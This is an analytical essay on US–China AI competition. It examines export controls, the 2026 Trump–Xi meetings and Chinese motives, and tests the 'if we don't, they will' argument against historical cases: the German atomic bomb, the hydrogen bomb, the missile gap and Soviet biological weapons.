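In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a considerably better chip, under certain conditions. If export controls had been driving China's chip programme, permission to buy should have made it less urgent. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China was trying to build its own chips instead, and Bessent thought it was probably many years behind.

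This fits the independence claim fairly well, because China wanted its own chips before the controls and still wanted them after Washington relaxed them. But it also fits the view that China is reacting to American policy and has learned not to rely on American suppliers. A company whose supplier has cut it off once will look for another, even if the first offers to sell to it again. On this account, Chinese effort increases when America tightens controls and stays at the higher level when America loosens them.

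The two explanations lead to different advice. If China's chip programme is independent of American policy, controls don't affect China's determination, and Americans can judge them only by how much they slow China down. If it works like a ratchet, each new restriction permanently increases Chinese effort, and later American restraint will undo less than critics hope.

A third explanation for the missing H200 orders is that Chinese labs had less need to buy the chips because they could rent better ones abroad, for example in Malaysia. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Washington left a Biden-era licensing rule unenforced from early 2025 until November 2026, which let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. If this explains the missing orders, they are weak evidence about Chinese determination.

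### Accusations and counter-controls

In a memo of 23 April 2026, three weeks before Trump was due in Beijing, the White House accused China-based entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026), the accusation appears to stem from American companies' suspicions about thousands of fake user accounts. On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web.

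The May summit went ahead, and the two leaders agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xi arrived in Washington about two weeks after the September accusation. A government that reacted strongly to every American move might have called off the meetings.

The official reply came in June, when People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. It described AI as an asset shared by all humanity. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, and China gains if other countries think of American technology as something to share.

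The draft export controls of 16 October look more like retaliation. They resemble America's controls and came five weeks after the agencies' accusation. China made a similar move in August 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its restricted list while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business. But countries often protect valuable technology, and by October 2026 Chinese labs had models worth protecting. The ministry also listed preventing misuse as one of its aims. American policy was very likely a cause of the draft, though not the only one.

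If the draft leads Chinese labs to publish less, the rest of the world, including American labs, will learn less from them, which could slow everyone a little. But it would also make it harder for the US government to tell how far along China is, and governments tend to assume the worst when they lack that kind of information.

### What the 2026 meetings produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Their governments' accounts differ enough that it is worth checking who said what.

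The meeting in Beijing on 13–15 May produced only an agreement to start a dialogue. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned September talks the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. The two governments had done little together on AI before then. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

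The September summit in Washington went somewhat further. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

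CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS News that the working groups might keep disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese state media kept using "artificial intelligence" in September and November. The discrepancy is trivial, but it shows why an American account of what China agreed to needs to be compared with a Chinese one.

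In November the difference was larger. The leaders met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports only a more general remark, attributed to Xi alone, about keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

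The two governments appear to have a dialogue, an incident channel without published rules, and a spoken understanding about military AI for which the main evidence is Bessent's word. None of these limits how fast either country develops AI or requires either to let the other inspect anything.

### Why each side came to the table

Bessent believes that China talks because America is ahead. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and some commentators instead attributed America's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Each explanation flatters the side that offers it, and both are equally consistent with the two governments' participation in talks.

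Chinese researchers tend to give a less competitive reason. A text from Tsinghua University warns that when major powers deeply distrust each other, one could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI might put biological weapons within reach of small groups or individuals. These dangers would threaten China whichever country led in AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the May summit as a step towards a more pragmatic handling of AI. Tsinghua and Fudan are state universities, and their scholars have good reason not to contradict Chinese diplomacy. But many American researchers share the fears expressed at Tsinghua, which makes it less likely that anyone invented them for diplomatic purposes.

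The most revealing Chinese statement on America's wish to lead came from the foreign minister, Wang Yi, after Xi's state visit in September. He said that a fair relationship meant rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and that on AI the two countries should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. Xinhua reported his remarks in *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

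Because China is behind, it has an interest in persuading America that leading is unfair, and Wang might say something else if China were ahead. Still, his remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing ignores America's aims. Chinese officials have noticed that America wants a lasting advantage, and they object to it.

The American side has also limited what the talks could achieve. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Bessent argued in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither government is known to have offered an agreement to slow down, so the lack of one can't count as a Chinese refusal.

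### The restrictions of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued its new chip rule. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, and exporters need one to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Systems for online retailers and social media companies are exempt, Reuters reported.

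The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and Beijing promised whatever countermeasures were necessary. The day after that, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

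The controls did not wreck the talks, though a critic of them might have expected that. But AI was a small part of what was at stake. The two leaders had a trade truce to protect, which runs out on 10 January 2027, and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. China may have tolerated the chip rule to protect trade, while deciding to spend more on chips at home. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente.

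Over the coming year, the rule should help separate the explanations for the missing H200 orders. If Chinese companies start buying H200s, they were probably holding off because they could rent something better abroad. If they still don't buy and Beijing raises its spending on chips, the ratchet explanation becomes more likely. If they don't buy and spending stays on course, China is following a plan that American policy barely affects.

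### What American restraint would change

The closest the United States has come to restraint so far is allowing China to buy certain chips. This is a poor substitute for a slowdown, because it gives China more computing power while American labs continue at full speed.

If America really slowed down, different parts of China's effort would probably respond differently. American restraint would do least to slow the AI+ programme, because its purpose is to make Chinese factories, hospitals and offices more productive. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek might even speed up if they saw a chance to overtake. The army has the clearest reason to respond, since it measures itself against America in its own documents, but it would pay more attention to American weapons than to American chatbots. The chip programme might not slow at all if American policy can speed it up but not slow it down.

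A state programme to reach superintelligence probably doesn't exist yet, but it would be the part of China's AI effort most sensitive to American behaviour. Rendall and colleagues fear that the story of a race could lead to such a programme. The evidence since 2022 gives that fear only limited support. There has been more money for chips, more secrecy and some talk of superintelligence from Chinese executives, but no visible crash programme.

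One can be very confident that b is large, and fairly confident that r is above zero for chips and export rules. For superintelligence itself, the evidence is too thin to estimate r even roughly. The independence claim is therefore false for China's AI effort as a whole, though for much of that effort it is accurate enough to plan by. When applied to a Chinese race to superintelligence, the claim is a prediction about how a programme that probably hasn't started would respond to an American slowdown that nobody has tried.

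## Tests of the same reasoning in past weapons programmes

Americans have argued "if we don't, they will" about past weapons programmes. Nobody has tested how a Chinese superintelligence programme would respond to American restraint, but in the four cases below, historians later learned a good deal about what the rival was doing. The rival was Nazi Germany in the first case and the Soviet Union in the other three.

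### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt told Alexander Sachs, the economist who brought him the letter, that the aim was to keep the Nazis from blowing Americans up.

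The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and its army was paying for uranium research by the autumn of 1939. But the historian Mark Walker has shown that in early 1942 army officials decided a bomb would come too late to affect the war. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, reached much the same view after a briefing from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. German scientists kept trying to build a reactor but never got one to sustain a chain reaction. By a common estimate, their project cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

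German leaders made these decisions knowing almost nothing about the American project. In August 1945 Heisenberg, one of ten captured German scientists whom the British were secretly recording, at first refused to believe that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. The German effort was therefore independent of the American one, as the independence claim requires. But it was also tiny, so "they'll do it whatever we do" was still a wrong prediction about Germany. The case can't show how Germany would have reacted to an American project it knew about.

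Evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme reached the Allies in stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany wasn't going to get a bomb. They seem to have made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they did say. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. He later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that America wouldn't have to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

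Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project from Britain, resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes him as saying that he had doubted from the beginning that his presence was justified, but had stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. Hardly anyone else left. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, and that others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan.

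The project didn't slow down either. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, told a 1954 hearing that its scientists had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered. General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, told the same hearing that he had come to consider Russia the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942. Fear of Germany explains why America started, but by 1945 the project had other purposes. Proof that China isn't racing might likewise do little to slow American AI companies, which have many other reasons to continue.

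In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer's group also worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. Arthur Compton, who was overseeing the work, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending humanity. In the terms used earlier, he gave an enormous value to w, which measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to the rival's dominance. Calculations soon showed that the fire couldn't spread. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to rule out losing control of a superintelligence.

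The Soviet Union did respond to the Manhattan Project, which was meant to beat Germany. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Spies supplied much more detail. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* how Stalin turned a modest programme into an all-out one within two weeks of Hiroshima.

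The dominance claim also did badly. America had the only atomic bombs for four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, yet in that time Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. This was partly because America had only about a dozen bombs even in 1947. Truman was also unwilling to threaten Moscow with them openly, so America lacked political will, the second condition in Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the same monopoly.

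### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many Americans had expected. Some officials and scientists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. America's Atomic Energy Commission put the question of whether to build it to President Truman in a memorandum, published in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The commissioners wrote that a single hydrogen bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

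The commission had first asked its scientific advisers, whose chairman was Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the super, even though they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Their report also recommended making more fissionable material and developing smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield.

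They disagreed about what America should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have one within a decade, and argued that an American effort wouldn't deter a Soviet one. If the Russians used such a bomb, they argued, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

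The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted America to renounce it conditionally, inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because America could probably detect a test from far away, as it had just detected the Soviet atomic bomb. America would hold back, watch, and race only if its rival did. Instead of trusting Stalin, it would rely on detecting any cheating in time to respond.

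Truman decided against both groups on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted only a few minutes. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the question, later recounted that the president asked whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers said yes, Truman replied that in that case America had no choice. This is the inevitability premise in its simplest form, because it infers what America must do directly from what the rival could do. Truman put the decision more mildly in public. According to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he had only told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, as McGeorge Bundy recounted in The New York Review of Books.

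Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that nobody in either country knew how to build a hydrogen bomb at that point. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with the design that worked only in the spring of 1951. In that design, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel.

Soviet records that became public in the 1990s show what the other side was doing. German Goncharov, a physicist who had helped to design the first Soviet two-stage bomb, used them in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* and *The Race Accelerates*. His chronology has Soviet decisions following American news again and again:

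- In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy who had worked at Los Alamos, handed over detailed American ideas for the bomb. Stalin had a translation in April, and in June his government ordered scientists to find out whether such a bomb was possible.
- By mid-1949 Soviet scientists had drawn up plans for further work, but Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, made no new decisions until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. On 26 February the government ordered its scientists to build a hydrogen bomb.
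- On 1 November 1952 America tested Mike, its first two-stage device. A month later Beria told his scientists to marshal every effort.
- On 1 March 1954 America tested a larger design. The news convinced Soviet scientists that an effective method existed, and that March and April they found it.

This is strong evidence against complete independence, though the timing in early 1950 is weaker evidence than it looks. Soviet bomb designers had been busy with their first atomic test until August 1949, and the government approved detailed plans in 26 days, so it had probably prepared them beforehand. Soviet scientists also had ideas of their own. In September 1945, the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, without having seen any of the intelligence from America.

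Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, disputes Goncharov's account. He dates the Soviet crash programme to June 1948, well before the American one, whereas Goncharov thinks that month's orders were for a feasibility study. One of the orders gave a Moscow institute 48 hours to set up a new team of theorists, which suggests some urgency. But Gorelik also says that Fuchs's report led Stalin to increase the effort. If he is right, Truman's announcement didn't start the race, though earlier American work helped to start it.

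The best testimony for the independence claim comes from Andrei Sakharov, who joined that team, became the Soviet Union's leading bomb designer and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik translates, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Beria knew what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. He thought they would have taken any American pause as either a trick or "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and pressed ahead either way. He concluded that Teller, who had campaigned for the American bomb, had been right.

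Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and didn't attend Stalin's meetings, so this is a judgement about Stalin's character rather than a report of what Stalin said. It fits what historians know of Stalin, and it is compatible with Goncharov's chronology, because a government can speed up when its rival does and still refuse to slow down when its rival does. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had opposed the crash programme, warned in 1952 that a public American effort would "force the Russians even more" into developing the bomb. His warning is compatible with Sakharov's view for the same reason.

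Sakharov's argument refutes the majority's hope that America could lead by example, but it is a weaker objection to Fermi and Rabi's plan. If Stalin had gone ahead, America would have detected a test and could have started its own programme then. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered whether that would have been too late. He thought the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer to find a better design without American tests to show that one existed. Even in the worst case he considered plausible, he expected no disaster, because America already had many very powerful atomic bombs.

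York wrote before the archives opened and may have underestimated the Soviet designers. Wellerstein and Geist argue that the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb, which Americans long dismissed as a dead end, was probably crucial to finding the two-stage design. The Soviet Union tested that first bomb in August 1953, and it yielded 400 kilotons, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. An aircraft could carry it, while America's far more powerful Mike device weighed some 80 tons.

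A later memorandum in the US State Department's records says it would be "disastrous" if the Russians had about a hundred deliverable thermonuclear weapons before America did. Nobody can check that prediction, because neither side got far enough ahead. The Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft in November 1955, three years after the American Mike test. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* calls the result a rough tie. It also notes that Sakharov, like his American counterparts, justified his work by the danger of the other side having a monopoly.

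### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast by American intelligence agencies, said the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

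In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles. Its first, the R-7, needed an enormous launch pad and many hours of preparation, so Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, deployed only a handful and waited for a better design. He hid the weakness by boasting in November 1959 that one factory had made 250 missiles in a year. American satellites, which began returning photographs in August 1960, eventually showed how few missiles there were. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

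The missile gap forecast was mostly about how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but Americans took it as a forecast of how many they would produce. Anyone who infers a Chinese crash programme in AI from China's factories and engineers makes the same mistake. The missile gap also shows why the mistake is easy to make, since Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe the Soviet Union was ahead.

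America was by then building far more missiles than the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had started the main programmes, and Kennedy enlarged them even after his officials knew there was no missile gap. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, America had roughly 180 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had a few dozen.

The American build-up affected Soviet plans. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he put missiles in Cuba mainly to protect it from invasion, but also to even the balance of power. After he withdrew them, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet Union approved two new long-range missiles in 1962 and 1963 and later deployed hundreds of them. In a speech in September 1967, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to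 the American one. He also admitted that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

Later events support the other side. America stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, at 1,054. The Soviet Union overtook it within about three years and had around 1,500 by 1972. Harold Brown, one of McNamara's successors, summed up the pattern in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Chinese chip policy may follow the same pattern. But the missile case is an imperfect test of restraint, because America began fitting several warheads to each missile in 1970. Its warhead count kept rising while its missile count stayed the same, so Soviet planners had no reason to think that it had stopped.

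America's real lead was far larger than the Soviet lead it had feared. In 1962 it had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which may have helped persuade Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. But Kennedy had to promise not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. His advisers feared that a few Soviet warheads would get through. Although an eight-to-one lead was enough for a favourable bargain, it was far too small to let America impose its terms on another major power.

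### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. America then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened for signature a convention that banned developing, producing or keeping such weapons. The convention came into force in 1975 and had no provision for inspections.

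The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Around 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes and factories that secretly worked on weapons, in some cases by altering the genes of microbes. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the network in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Biopreparat and the army's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of Biopreparat's directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

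This case supports the independence claim better than any other. The United States ended its programme, announced the decision publicly and destroyed its weapons, yet the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. American restraint may even have tempted Soviet leaders to expand by leaving them without a competitor. The Soviet programme also had domestic sponsors. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biologist, persuaded the military to back genetic engineering, partly because Soviet biology had fallen badly behind and needed the money.

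Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that America was still making weapons in secret. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false stories about a continuing American programme. If so, Soviet leaders were partly reacting to an American programme that didn't exist, which seriously complicates this case.

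Restraint is no more useful to a president deciding whether to stop a weapons programme if the rival disbelieves it than if the rival ignores it. But the two problems need different remedies. Inspections might have reassured a Soviet government acting out of fear, but they could only have exposed one acting out of ambition. The convention had no inspections, so historians can't tell how much of the Soviet programme came from fear.

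The Soviet Union had a near monopoly on the most advanced biological weapons for almost two decades but gained no dominance from them. It collapsed in 1991 with the programme still running. It couldn't openly threaten others with weapons it had sworn it didn't have. Germs are also slow and hard to aim, and they can spread back to the country that releases them. Above all, America could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers had made this point in 1969, when they judged that germ weapons added little to America's defences and that poorer countries might learn from an American programme how to make them cheaply.

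The independence claim was therefore largely true, but the dominance claim was false, and America lost little by holding back. Resuming production would not have stopped the Soviet programme or prevented the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The result might have been different if the two countries had gone to war.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What Americans believed | What was true | Did the rival's effort depend on America's? | Did a lead bring dominance? |
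|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might get it first | Small research project | No, but Germany knew little of America's | Not over the Soviet Union, in four years of monopoly |
| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union could build it | It could, and did | Partly: American work sped it up, but restraint might not have slowed it | No |
| Missile gap | Hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1961–62 | About four in 1961 | Partly: the later build-up was in part a reaction | No, though it helped America over Cuba |
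| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union would mostly keep its word | Large secret programme | Little, unless Soviet leaders thought America was cheating | No |

The United States overestimated German physicists and Soviet missiles but underestimated Soviet germ weapons, so history gives no simple rule for correcting today's estimates of China. Soviet public statements didn't help much either, because Khrushchev's boasts and his successors' promises were false.

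Four cases can't establish how often the argument is right, especially as three of them involve the same rival. The cases are also famous partly because somebody was badly wrong. Races that never began leave few records, so a list of weapons programmes will make rivals look more determined than they usually are.

The choice of cases also affects the dominance claim. All four took place in the twentieth century between industrial powers that could copy each other within a few years. In the First Opium War, by contrast, Britain's technological lead was large enough for it to dictate terms to another major power. With steamships and better guns, it forced China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong in 1842. Chinese schoolchildren learn about that war, which may make China's leaders readier than American leaders to believe that it could happen again.

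### How AI differs

The General Advisory Committee wanted the government to explain that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen uses outside war. Factories and hospitals would have lost nothing if the government had given it up. AI earns money, so a government that holds back has to restrain companies and customers as well as its army. The build claim is therefore stronger for AI than it was for any of the four weapons. Rapid progress is also weaker evidence of a race, because companies would be improving AI even without a race.

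Governments ran all four weapons programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at general AI across 37 countries. Most were probably far from the frontier, but no such list existed for hydrogen bombs in 1950. Rendall and colleagues also compare today's technology lobby with earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. Aircraft companies and the air force were such groups during the missile gap, since both wanted more missiles.

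Nuclear tests were easy to detect, missiles could be detected once America had satellites, and germ weapons were nearly impossible to detect because a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. AI falls somewhere in between, because satellites can show a large data centre but not what it is training. A plan like Fermi and Rabi's, which depends on detecting a rival's move, would therefore be riskier for AI than it was for the hydrogen bomb, though less hopeless than for germ weapons.

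The nuclear rivals did find that helping each other in some ways served their own interests. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control in the same way. They regard losing control to a more intelligent AI as a danger that past arms races did not pose.

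Americans who favoured restraint on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and germ weapons in 1969 could argue that if the Soviet Union cheated, America could still retaliate with the nuclear weapons it already had. Advocates of racing to superintelligence fear that superintelligence could take that protection away, in which case neither precedent would be a good guide to AI. If nuclear weapons would still deter a country with the best AI, both precedents suggest that a democracy could survive coming second.
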